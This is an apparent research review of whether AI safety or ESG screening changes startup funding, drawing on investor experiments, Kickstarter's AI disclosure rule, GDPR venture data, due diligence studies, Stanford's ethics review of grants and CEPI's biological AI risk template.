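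The second experiment varied what the claim was about. Environmental promises made early-stage startups seem less risky, and social promises made growing startups seem more rewarding. In records for over 2,000 startups, Chan also found that those with stronger ESG claims had raised more money. The experiments show that wording can change perceptions, but the funding records leave the same doubt as Impink's, since startups with more money can more easily afford a specific commitment.

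Angels also prefer evidence that is expensive to produce. In *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?*, an experiment with 68 of them, certificates generally counted for more than claims about sustainability, which cost little to make. But certificates did more harm than claims when the startup's past conduct contradicted them, such as when it had bought from a supplier with a poor environmental record. A safety certificate might backfire in the same way if Tern had ignored complaints from clinics.

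Claims that are easy to make do not fail in every experiment. *Signaling sustainability* (Shahid, Liouka and Deligianni, 2024) tested an outside certificate and a label that startups gave themselves, using two samples of online workers and one of angel investors. It concluded that such signals can improve a startup's chances of raising money. The evidence that specific, checkable claims help is more consistent than the evidence that vague ones fail.

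Chan's positive results for strong claims also conflict with Zhang and Zou's finding that venture investors penalized ESG startups. The wording may explain part of the difference, because investors can learn more about what a startup will do from a specific commitment than from a mission, which only states its aims. The stakes also differed, since Zhang and Zou's investors expected their ratings to bring them real deals.

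### Would a safety measure do better than an ESG label?

An ESG mission can suggest that the founders have a goal besides profit. If Tern said it wanted to serve poor communities, an investor might expect it to choose less profitable clinics. A safety test could instead make the product easier to sell. Suppose an outside test costs Tern $150,000 and cuts the chance of a $5 million lawsuit from 8% to 2%, which saves $300,000 on average. It also raises the chance of a hospital contract worth $400,000 in profit by 50 percentage points, which adds $200,000 on average. An investor who believed these numbers would value the test at $350,000 after its cost. If patients never sued and hospitals never asked for test results, Tern would lose the $150,000 it spent on the test.

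Two other experiments give some support to the hopeful case. *Complementarity of Signals in Early-Stage Equity Investment Decisions* reports that investors were 72% more likely to show interest in investing in a technology startup when they could see both an expert certification of its product and its prominent customers. In *Fruitless effort?*, nonprofessional investors judged a company more favourably if it described its risk management specifically than if it did not mention the subject. Neither experiment tested AI safety, but both concern product quality or company risk rather than a social mission. Most investors in the survey Fehlinger reported also expected responsible AI companies to do better.

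The penalty could still carry over to safety. An investor who had never thought about patients with chest pain might learn of the danger from Tern's own test report, and then prefer a rival that mentioned no such problem. Investors might also expect a startup with a safety programme to launch products slowly. In the founder experiment, the penalty came mainly from men, founders who were not Democrats, smaller startups and startups without an ESG focus. This suggests that part of the penalty reflects American politics around ESG, and attitudes to AI safety may divide people differently.

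The founders' reaction seems more likely than the investors' to carry over to AI safety requirements. Founders avoided environmental investors partly because they expected costly requirements, and a safety test is such a requirement. A fixed test that costs $150,000 may worry them less than an open-ended mission, especially if the investor pays for the test. But some founders may still avoid investors who screen for safety, so those investors would never get to screen them.

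### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could adapt Zhang and Zou's design by showing venture investors invented AI startups and promising introductions to real ones. Each profile would combine features at random:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Safety practice | No mention; a general commitment to responsible AI; an outside test with its result; an environmental mission |
| Customers | Large buyers ask for test results; no mention |
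| Legal exposure | The product advises patients; the product only books appointments |
| Launch | On time; two months late |
| Business | Founders' experience, revenue, growth, valuation and model supplier |

The outside test should come with a believable result, such as 496 of 500 emergency messages forwarded to a nurse. The general commitment would show whether a promise alone has any effect, and the environmental mission would show whether these investors penalise ESG, as Zhang and Zou's investors did. If the test raised interest only when customers asked for results, investors would be rewarding sales. If it raised interest mainly for products that advise patients, they would more likely be thinking about liability.

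Investors would score their interest in contacting each startup, the profit they expect and the price they would pay. They should also score risk, because a safety test should work partly by reducing it. Investors scored risk in *Impact Investing and Venture Capital Industry*, an earlier paper on Zhang and Zou's investor experiment. A paid list of safety-tested startups would then measure investors' taste for safety. To study founders, researchers could vary whether an investor requires a safety test before investing and who pays for it.

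The number of investors needed can be worked out from the precision of the earlier study. A 5% change from a score of 60.7 is about 3.04 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, must be no more than the effect divided by 2.8. Zhang and Zou's standard error was 1.45 with 129 investors, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample:

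129 × [1.45 / (3.04 / 2.8)]² ≈ 230 investors

That assumes each investor rates about 14 startups, split evenly between those with a safety test and those without one. By the same calculation, Zhang and Zou's sample had only about a 55% chance of detecting a 5% effect. With four versions of the safety practice, each comparison would use half as many profiles, so the experiment would need about 460 investors. Finding out whether customers' demands change the effect of a test by 5% would take about 920 investors, even with only two versions of the demands and two of the test.

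Recruiting 460 investors would be hard. About 6% of the founders whom Zhang and Zou's recruiters approached took part. At that rate, researchers would have to invite roughly 7,700 investors, more than the 5,015 in the PitchBook data that Zhang and Zou used for comparison. They would probably have to recruit in several countries or work through investor networks, whose members may care more about responsible AI than other investors do. Recruiting enough founders would be easier, because about 340 would be enough if each rated 20 investors, two of whom required a safety test.

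Ratings are also only the first step towards money. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) randomly varied which facts each investor saw about real startups that were raising funds. Investors responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to a startup's growth or its existing lead investors. Researchers could use the same method to show a startup's real safety results to some investors but not others. This would avoid the need to invent companies, but it would work only with startups that had already run a safety test.

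A field experiment of this kind would need many more investors, because a reply is a yes or a no and contains less information than a score. If 10% of investors normally reply to a pitch, detecting a rise to 10.5% would require about 115,000 of them. *Content vs. Design in Startup Pitch Decks* describes a randomised trial with nearly 35,000 investors, so large trials are possible, but one of that size could reliably detect only a rise to about 10.9%. Many replies also don't lead to investment. Researchers could measure access to capital more directly by following the introductions for a year or more and recording which startups received offers, how long the offers took and what the valuations were.

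## Natural experiments: funding before and after a rule changed

When a new rule covers some projects and not others, researchers can compare how funding changed in the two groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among uncovered projects from the change among covered ones. It uses real funding decisions, unlike Zhang and Zou's profile ratings, but researchers do not control which projects the rule covers or what else happens at the same time. The cases closest to safety screening are a crowdfunding site's rule on disclosing AI use and the European Union's privacy law, though neither requires a safety test.

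### Kickstarter's rule on disclosing AI use

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people pledge money to a project and usually receive the finished product or another reward if it goes ahead. The creator sets a funding goal and gets nothing if pledges fall short. Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) set a new rule for projects submitted from 29 August 2023. Creators who used AI to generate images, text or other output had to explain how they would use it and which parts of the work would be original. Their explanation appeared in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. Staff reviewed the submissions, and Kickstarter could suspend a project if its creator did not disclose AI use properly.

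Kickstarter's rule was stricter for creators building AI tools, who had to disclose their data sources and how those sources handled consent and credit. Kickstarter was unlikely to allow a project whose sources had no safeguards for consent. This requirement resembles safety screening, because the origin of training data is a common safety criterion and Kickstarter could refuse the project. But refused projects never raise money on the site, so campaign records can't be used to count how many the requirement stopped.

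In *How to Disclose?*, Ning Wang and Chen Liang measured what happened to the campaigns that did run. They collected 35,832 campaigns that ended between August 2022 and August 2024, and counted a campaign as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 132 terms, such as "neural network" or "ChatGPT". About 15% of the campaigns were AI-related, and the rest served as the comparison group.

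Pledges to AI-related campaigns and other campaigns followed similar trends in the year before the rule, but the AI-related campaigns then fell behind. Wang and Liang estimate that AI-related campaigns raised 39.8% less money, from 23.9% fewer backers, than if they had kept pace with the others.

### What a 39.8% fall means in dollars

The percentages come from a model of this form:

log(pledges + 1) = α + β₁ × AI + β₂ × After + β₃ × (AI × After) + controls

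- **AI** is 1 for an AI-related campaign and 0 for any other.
- **After** is 1 if the campaign ended after the rule began.
- **β₁** is the gap between the two groups before the rule.
- **β₂** is the change that all campaigns shared.
- **β₃** is the extra change for AI-related campaigns, which the study treats as the effect of the rule.

The controls are the funding goal, the product category, the month of launch and the creator's past successes, among others. The estimate of β₃ is −0.507. Because the model uses logarithms, this converts to a percentage change of e^(−0.507) − 1 = −0.398, or −39.8%. For backers, β₃ is −0.273, which converts to e^(−0.273) − 1 = −0.239, or −23.9%. Both results match the published percentages.

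Before the rule, AI-related campaigns raised about 25% more than otherwise similar campaigns. Suppose a campaign without AI raised $10,000 then, and such campaigns raised 10% less a year later for reasons unrelated to the rule. The $10,000 and the 10% are invented, and the rest of the table is calculated from them and the estimates.

| Campaign | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $10,000 | $9,000 |
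| AI-related, if it had kept pace | $12,500 | $11,250 |
| AI-related, with the estimated effect | $12,500 | $6,776 |

AI-related campaigns raised $4,474 less on average than they otherwise would have, with a 95% confidence interval of about $3,200 to $5,600. The money raised fell by a larger percentage than the number of backers, so the average pledge also fell, by roughly 21%.

If the creator's goal was $8,000, the loss is much worse, because pledges of $6,776 fall short and bring in nothing. In the data, the share of AI-related campaigns that reached their goal fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to other campaigns. The 39.8% drop describes a typical campaign. Because the analysis uses logarithms, a $2 million campaign counts no more than a $2,000 one, so AI projects as a group did not necessarily lose 39.8% of their money.

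### Most AI-related campaigns disclosed nothing

The keyword method identifies campaigns that mention AI, whether or not their creators had to disclose using it. It found about 5,300 such campaigns over the two years, but only 1,185 included a disclosure. If AI-related campaigns were equally common before and after the rule, fewer than four in ten of those that ended after it disclosed any AI use. The 39.8% therefore averages campaigns with a disclosure and a larger number without one.

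Wang and Liang also ran a narrower comparison of 4,880 campaigns, matching each campaign that disclosed AI use, and each that disclosed none, with a similar one from before the rule. The estimate of β₃ was −1.003, a 63% fall in money raised. We would expect a larger fall if the disclosures themselves put backers off. But the matched campaigns from before the rule may not have used AI, so part of the fall could reflect weaker projects by creators who relied on AI, which backers might have avoided even without disclosure.

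### Explicit disclosures and effusive ones

The wording of a disclosure was strongly related to how much a campaign raised. Wang and Liang used an AI model to rate how explicit each disclosure was, how authentic (personal and honest) it seemed, and how much of the work AI had done. A separate program scored its emotional tone. Campaigns with explicit disclosures raised about twice as much as those with vague ones, other things equal, and authentic disclosures had a similar advantage over impersonal ones. Campaigns with effusive disclosures raised about 40% less than those with restrained ones. Campaigns in which AI had done most of the work raised about 55% less than those in which it had only helped.

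Creators who write clearly may also make better products, so these differences do not prove that wording matters. The four online experiments give better evidence because they set one feature of a project's AI disclosure high or low at random. Their 318 participants each read about a real Kickstarter project and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale.

| Feature of the disclosure | High | Low |
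|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Authentic | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Effusive | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| AI did most of the work | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Participants thought creators who relied heavily on AI were less competent, and suspected effusive creators of exaggerating what their AI could do. Each version had only about 40 readers, nobody spent any money, and the averages leave out 52 people who misjudged the feature being varied, though including them gave similar results. The experiments show that wording can change people's willingness to pledge. But because every participant saw some kind of disclosure, the experiments do not test whether disclosing AI use reduces the money a project raises.

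### Other studies of the same rule

In *Will Your AI Turn Backers Away?*, Singhal, Kim and Yoon (2025) analysed more than 63,000 Kickstarter projects launched between 2022 and 2024. Disclosing AI use reduced a campaign's chance of success, mainly because fewer people backed it and not because creators set different goals. The effect was larger for technology projects, which is surprising if backers mainly object to AI replacing artists. It was smaller when the campaign description was easy to read and more subjective. The result for subjective descriptions seems to conflict with another study's finding that explicit, factual disclosures have an advantage, but a subjective description may also be personal, and the two studies measured different parts of the page.

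Bai, Yao and Xu (2026), in *The Transparency Penalty Unraveled*, examined 41,073 projects. They reweighted the projects so that those with and without a disclosure had similar measured characteristics, and again found that those with a disclosure received less funding. The penalty was weaker for AI-generated images than for AI-generated text, especially when the AI content was part of the final product. Bai and colleagues describe their result as an association, since reweighting cannot remove unmeasured differences.

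In all three studies, campaigns with AI disclosures did worse. But the studies cover Kickstarter over much the same period, so many campaigns probably appear in more than one of them. The matching results make a statistical mistake less likely, but if something else happened to AI projects on Kickstarter in late 2023, it could have skewed all three results.

### Why the Kickstarter penalty is not a safety penalty

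Public opinion of AI was changing as the rule came in. Generative AI also made low-effort campaigns much easier to produce, so the average AI project may have become worse. Similar trends before August 2023 do not rule out a change that began around then.

The backers were also buying rewards. Someone who orders an illustrated book may want a person to have drawn it, so a disclosure that AI drew it would make the book less attractive to them. An investor in Tern already knows that its product is an AI agent and wants to know whether the agent works. A disclosure that the agent forwarded 496 of 500 emergency messages to a nurse would be good news for that investor. The Kickstarter data don't show how funders respond to that kind of safety information.

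The rule has also changed. Under Kickstarter's *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?*, creators answer two yes-or-no questions about generative AI and explain any "yes" answers. Kickstarter now also bars projects in which AI output makes up most of the work. An honest answer can therefore get a project removed, so some creators have more reason to hide their AI use than they did in 2023.

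Compulsory disclosure can shift funding even if no project changes what it does. Backers had less information before the rule, and apparently some would have pledged less if they had known about the AI. If a funder made AI companies publish their test results, funding might shift in a similar way, but towards companies with good results as well as away from those with bad ones.

### European venture deals after the GDPR

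The GDPR resembles a safety requirement more closely, because it obliges companies to change how they handle people's data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. A startup could not avoid the GDPR by finding another investor, as it could with a single fund's safety condition, so the GDPR should affect funding more than one fund's screening would.

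*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, summarises the results in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). After enforcement began, EU startups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American startups. The fall was about 31% for startups that relied more heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The overall fall was largest in the first six months.

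Investors reacted much less in the two years between the law's adoption and its enforcement, when companies knew the text but faced no fines. Large technology platforms also announced many of their own compliance rules only around May 2018, so startups that depended on those platforms may not have known earlier what compliance would cost.

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) reports that the number of first funding rounds in the EU fell by 17.8% relative to the comparison group, so some startups probably never got going. The decline was 22.7% for companies that sold to consumers and 12.4% for those that sold to businesses.

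A fall relative to the United States can overstate how much Europe lost. Suppose Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month, and the GDPR led investors to move ten a month from Europe to the United States. Europe would then have 90 deals and the United States 110. The ratio of European to American deals would fall by 18%, although Europe lost only 10% of its deals and the total stayed the same. Jia, Jin and Wagman found a similar fall when they compared the EU with countries other than the United States, which makes this less of a concern, but investors could have moved money to those countries too.

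### Investors far from the startup

In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the same economists and Mario Leccese separated deals from 2014 to 2019 by the location of the lead investor to see who withdrew. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in US startups. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on European investors is therefore less certain than the overall 26.1% suggests.

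Some American investors stayed. The probability that a deal included both EU and American investors rose by about 37%, mainly because Americans joined rounds led by a European firm. Jia and colleagues argue that distant investors find it harder to judge whether a startup complies with the law, so they may avoid the startup or let a local investor do more of the checking.

Investors who cannot assess AI safety may react the same way. If a large customer or a regulator began to require safety tests, a generalist venture firm might avoid medical AI, or invest in Tern only if a firm that could interpret the results led the round. Tern would then have fewer possible lead investors, even if the number of firms willing to join its round stayed the same.

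The studies compare regions and types of company, not companies with good and bad privacy practices, so they don't show that investors moved money from careless startups to careful ones. A careful European startup may have lost an American investor because the investor could not tell that it was careful. Jia, Jin and Wagman also warn that it is difficult to generalise from the GDPR even to other privacy laws.

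### Apps that disappeared and apps that never appeared

Research on apps found even larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the GDPR reduces long-run consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

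Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control condition and left out a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. They believe other factors may explain the changes better. Without a control, anything else that removed apps from the store in 2018 will look like an effect of the GDPR. The venture studies at least compare Europe with places where the law applied less directly.

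The number of exits is also a poor measure of harm, because users lose almost nothing when an abandoned app disappears. The fall in new apps matters more, since some of the apps that were never released might have become popular. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive. The GDPR may therefore have improved conduct while reducing the number of new products. A safety requirement for AI startups could have both effects, and a study of funding alone would miss any improvement in conduct.

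### Measuring the effect of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, is more relevant to this question than the GDPR. It requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The GDPR results do not measure the Act's effect on funding, so an investor who expects it to drive money out of Europe is making a prediction. Investors' worries about regulation, such as those in the EIF survey, also do not show how many deals the Act prevented or delayed.

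Copying the GDPR design would be risky, because a few enormous American rounds would dominate any comparison of dollars invested. It would help to count deals instead, or to compare European startups whose products are high-risk under the Act with similar European startups whose products are not. Researchers would still have to choose a starting date carefully, since investors may react to a draft, to the final text or only when regulators can impose fines.

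### Startups that a venture firm investigated but did not fund

An investor's questions might also change a startup that the investor then turns down. Gonzalez-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The broader role of venture capital due diligence*, using records from a British fund that invests in young software companies. The records cover nearly 2,000 applicants, including the ones the fund rejected. An earlier draft, *Failed Venture Capital Fundraising Campaigns and Startup Growth* (González-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues, 2022), describes the study's design in detail.

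The fund sent about 31% of the applicants to due diligence and invested in 12 of them, or 0.6%. "Due diligence" here begins with the first formal meeting, earlier than in the survey by Gompers and colleagues. A startup that completed due diligence had several meetings, filled in detailed financial spreadsheets and answered questions from outside experts. Fewer than 3% of applicants reached the final stage.

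Startups that get such meetings are probably better to begin with, so the researchers needed some chance variation in which startups got them. The fund's software assigned three of the fund's 12 reviewers to each applicant, close to randomly once location was taken into account. Each reviewer gave a score from 1 to 4, and some were much more generous than others. For London startups after May 2018, the fund went ahead with due diligence only if at least one reviewer gave a 4. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 therefore led to due diligence, while scores of 1, 3 and 3, which have the same average, did not.

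Under this rule, a startup's chance of due diligence could depend heavily on which reviewers it happened to get. If three strict reviewers each give 5% of applicants a 4, the chance of getting at least one 4, and therefore due diligence, is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If three generous reviewers each give 20% of applicants a 4, it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The researchers calculated this chance for every startup from the scores its reviewers had given to other applicants. They then used these differences to estimate the effect of due diligence on startups that some reviewers would have selected and others would not.

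Due diligence helped startups grow, even without the fund's money. In a summary for BVCA, Gonzalez Uribe and Klingler-Vidra (2025), in *More Than Money*, put the average growth at 30% within two years. The 2022 draft also estimates that due diligence brought a startup £142,000 more from other investors, but that figure depends on an unusual conversion. The model's estimate was 2.74 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers divided it by the logarithm of the funding at the 75th percentile, and multiplied the result by that funding in pounds:

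2.74 / 13.46 × £698,000 ≈ £142,000

Estimates from a logarithmic model are not normally converted into money this way. At least half of the startups raised nothing afterwards, which makes any conversion unreliable. The same method applied to official company records gives only £45,000. The evidence that due diligence increased funding is therefore better than the evidence on how much it added.

The draft reported no robust effect on survival, but the published paper finds that startups that went through due diligence without getting the fund's money were less likely to continue. Gonzalez-Uribe and colleagues interpret this as faster growth for some companies and earlier closure for others. One reason they think founders learned from the process is that startups adopted more advanced website technology afterwards, even before raising outside money.

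Shasha Li, who discussed the paper at a finance conference, raised several doubts about it in *Reducing Entrepreneurial Capability Constraints* (2023). The selected startups may simply have been better, and generous reviewers seemed to write more feedback. If that feedback helped startups directly, the method would wrongly credit the benefit to due diligence. The evidence also comes from one fund, which put unusual effort into coaching applicants, and part of the follow-up period fell during the Covid pandemic.

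### What this implies for safety questions

If the result carries over, an investor's safety questions could affect many more startups than it funds. This fund investigated about 50 startups for every one it backed. If a partner's question leads Tern to fix its chest-pain problem, patients benefit even if the partner declines to invest.

The timing and depth of the questions probably matter. Almost all applicants received the reviewers' written comments by email, so due diligence had a benefit beyond that feedback. The fund also met informally with startups it had already decided not to back. The 2022 draft found no clear benefit from these meetings, but the comparison is weak because very few applicants got no meeting. Founders have more reason to work on an answer while they still hope to get the money. A fund that rejects all medical AI after reading a two-page summary is therefore unlikely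 to teach them anything about safety.

Better website technology helps a startup grow, so founders want to learn it anyway. They may be less willing to follow advice to spend $150,000 testing an AI agent for safety when that brings in no customers, particularly if the advice comes from an investor who has just turned them down.

Investors may do the least due diligence on the AI startups they most want to fund, and may never ask about safety. *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* used mobile phone signals to measure how long venture investors spent meeting startup employees before they invested. Investors spent less time in these meetings when the deal was popular, the market was busy, or the startup was far away.

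## Grant programmes that made a safety or ethics review a condition

A grant programme can easily ask every project it is about to fund the same questions and withhold the money until it gets answers, unlike an investor chasing a popular deal. Stanford University has done this with AI research since 2020. In the first year, no project lost its grant because of the review, and more than half of the researchers who answered a survey thought it had influenced their project's design. Funders of biological AI tools have since adopted conditions that are closer to safety screening, but they have published almost nothing about the results.

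### How Stanford's review works

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) gives a few large grants to teams and many smaller seed grants. Most AI research at Stanford needs no other ethics review. American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs) for research on people, but under federal rules these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. An IRB would examine how a team treats the volunteers who test a face-recognition system, but not what a repressive government might do with the system later.

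Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the review they designed to fill this gap. They attached it to grants because researchers who can avoid an IRB still need money, and because a voluntary review would attract mainly people who already cared about ethics.

Applicants submit their proposal with a short statement describing its risks to society as a whole, to groups within it, and to other parts of the world. For each risk, they name a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it and explain how their own design applies that principle. The organisers began asking for design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

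HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the review panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and another with a different perspective. For example, a doctor and a philosopher might both read a medical proposal. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score.

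The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams must reply. Its chairs handle the exchange, which takes one to two weeks according to the programme's own page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Teams add their answers and any new commitments to their original statement. Once the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and HAI releases the money. The panel can also recommend against funding, but HAI kept the final decision.

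### Three projects the panel questioned

One of the large grants was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked what would make the system help teachers instead of replacing them, and which students the training data would represent. It also noted that a tutor that learns to keep as many students as possible might concentrate on those who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The panel accepted the team's promise to design the system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room, test it with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity.

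A team with a seed grant wanted to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. It recognised that oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but said only that it would take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its research data but did not address what a company might do with the technology later. The researchers eventually promised to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper from the project, and the panel recommended the grant.

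These promises differ considerably in strength. Anyone who examines the finished tutoring system can check whether it needs a teacher. The stress researchers' promise requires only a few paragraphs per paper and does not bind an employer who buys a similar sensor.

Another team planned to build AI models for interpreting satellite and other remote images, and promised to use them only for sustainability. Panel members pointed out that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it. They suggested further safeguards, but did not require the team to reply before it got the money.

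### Results from the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked all six teams with large grants to reply, along with 10 of the 35 with seed grants, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually recommended all 41 proposals, but the long-run refusal rate could still be as high as 7% (the 95% upper limit).

The table shows how many of the 35 seed proposals raised each of the main risks. The panel's column counts only risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

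| Risk | Raised by the researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data or users that represent some groups poorly | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that an IRB should handle | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people have no say in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others ("dual use") | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Failure of the tool, or mistakes by its users | 2 | 4 |

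The panel found at least one risk that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 proposals. Most of the risks concern responsible AI in the broad sense, particularly fairness. Misuse and tool failure are closest to the safety criteria that a funder might apply to a product like Tern's. The panel had no product to test because it read plans for research that had mostly not begun.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers afterwards and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. The most quoted result is that 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design. The published chart shows 26 answers, 15 of them positive, including 5 from people who only "somewhat" agreed. Stanford University's page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

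Researchers from 12 projects did not answer the survey. The share who said the review changed something was 58%, but it would have been 39% if one researcher from each of those projects had answered that it changed nothing, or 71% if all 12 had answered that it did. The survey also left out the six large grants, although the panel had questioned all six teams.

The interviews suggest that definite changes were less common than the 58% implies. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change they had made. One engineering team that studies buildings made privacy its main research question after what a team member called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Another researcher changed how the project would work with local experts. Six more expected the review to shape their work but were too early in their projects to say how. Of the other six, five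 thought it had changed nothing, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

Replying to the panel may not have added much to the effect of writing the statement and reading the comments. Among survey respondents who had to reply, 4 of 6 reported an influence on their design, compared with 11 of 20 who did not have to. With only six people in the first group, one different answer would change its share by 17 percentage points. But one interviewee said that knowing a panel would read the statement was enough to make the team spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology.

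Every respondent was willing to go through the review again, though some only if HAI required it. Twenty of the 26 agreed that the panel should have the power to reject a proposal. Some interviewees, mainly engineers, were more hesitant. One worried that funding decisions would come to be based on a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Another thought that ethical doubts about a technology could make it more important to study. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have, since it would not share the blame for a harmful project it had approved.

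### What a comparison group would have shown

The evaluation has no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand. Some teams would have improved their plans anyway, after talking to colleagues or reading criticism of similar systems. About four-fifths of the survey respondents had discussed ethics within the previous month, so many were already familiar with the subject. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and report that a few researchers applied to HAI partly because of the review. Researchers who disliked the review may not have applied, and a survey of successful applicants would miss them.

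The organisers also evaluated their own programme, though they had outside researchers conduct the interviews, which should have made criticism easier. But the interviewees had just received money from HAI and might apply again, so they may have been reluctant to call a condition of the grant pointless.

The panel's concern scores, which the organisers use to set cutoffs for which teams must reply, could provide a better comparison. If the panel applies the cutoffs consistently, projects just above and just below the line should be about equally risky, and only those above it go through the exchange. A few years later, outside experts could read the papers from both groups, without knowing which teams had to reply, and judge how well each project had handled its risks. Ten returned seed projects are far too few, but several years of returned projects might be enough.

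That comparison would still not measure the effect of the statement, since every applicant writes one. To measure the effect of the whole review, a university could introduce it in randomly chosen grant programmes first and in the others a year later. Comparing applications between the two groups would also show whether the requirement deters anyone from applying.

### Stanford's experience by 2024

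The organisers described their experience in a letter to the US National Science Foundation, which was considering how to include ethics in its own grant process. By then, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding (Stanford HAI, 2024).

Bias was a risk in 80% of the projects, misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, and errors by the AI in 34%. In the first year, researchers and the panel together raised misuse in at most 18 of the 35 seed proposals, or 51%. AI may have become easier to misuse, or the panel may have become better at spotting the risk. The organisers also changed their categories, which makes the two misuse figures hard to compare.

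One team planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While using the examples in the statement template, the researchers realised that someone could use the same algorithm to find poisons, a serious risk they had apparently not considered before. They offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and to monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the panel voluntarily. This led the organisers to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine that other projects could use.

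Stanford HAI does not report how many of the 160 projects the panel altered, delayed or refused. According to the letter, the panel tells the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but the letter does not indicate whether this has ever happened. The only published counts of outcomes therefore come from the first year.

The organisers changed the procedure mainly to give researchers more help. Several interviewees in the first year had found the instructions vague, and one described the task as trying to "poke holes in your own story". For later applicants, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* lists common risks, with an example principle and commitment for each. It also tells them to leave out matters that an IRB will handle, which had taken up much of the first year's discussion. If a team and the panel cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

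The panel does most of the administrative work. Applicants write about a page, and none of the interviewees wanted to write less, though nearly all said a heavier process would take too much time. In an interview for Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Michael Bernstein said he had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised by how willing researchers were to return. David Magnus, another founder, called scaling up the biggest challenge. The first panel had 15 members. With two readers for each proposal, 41 proposals meant five or six readings per member, and 400 would mean about 53.

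Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first, which would roughly halve the number that professors read. The panel for 2021–2022 included two staff members. By 2024 the organisers advised the National Science Foundation that adding one or two reviewers to an existing merit panel might take less time than setting up a separate review. But this could weaken the condition, because a combined panel might let a brilliant proposal make up for poor safety planning. At Stanford, a team that has already won on merit must still satisfy the ethics panel.

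### CEPI's questions about biological AI tools

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine development. Some of its projects build biological AI tools, which are trained on biological data to predict or design things such as parts of a vaccine, but whose abilities could also help someone cause harm. CEPI's *AI tool risk identification template and process* (February 2026) is a form that applicants fill in so that CEPI can consider this risk before it invests.

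Applicants first describe the tool, its developer and its intended use. They must say whether the project includes laboratory work and whether that work is likely to create a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential. Six numbered items follow. The table shows how a hypothetical university team might complete the scored items for a model that designs vaccine components.

| CEPI's question | Scale | The team's answer |
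|---|---|---|
| 1. Could an expert use the tool to cause harm more easily than with existing methods? | 1 (no change) to 4 (significant increase) | 3 |
| 2. Could it help a non-expert cause harm, by accident or on purpose? | 1 (neutral) to 4 (greatly lowers the barrier) | 1 |
| 3. How far does it operate without human guidance? | 1 (not at all) to 4 (highly autonomous) | 2 |
| 4. How do the benefits compare with the risks? | 1 (benefits far greater) to 5 (risks far greater) | 2 |

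The team must justify each score and describe its safeguards. Under the fourth question, it must also say whether it will release the tool publicly and, if so, why. Release matters because a developer cannot withdraw a model that others have downloaded.

The fifth item covers safety measures. The team explains who will have access, whether it removed harmful data before training, and what limits it built into the interface. It also describes any tests by its own staff and by outsiders, and says whether the project includes time and money for safety testing. CEPI may pay for measures that reduce the risk, so a small team need not skip a test for lack of money.

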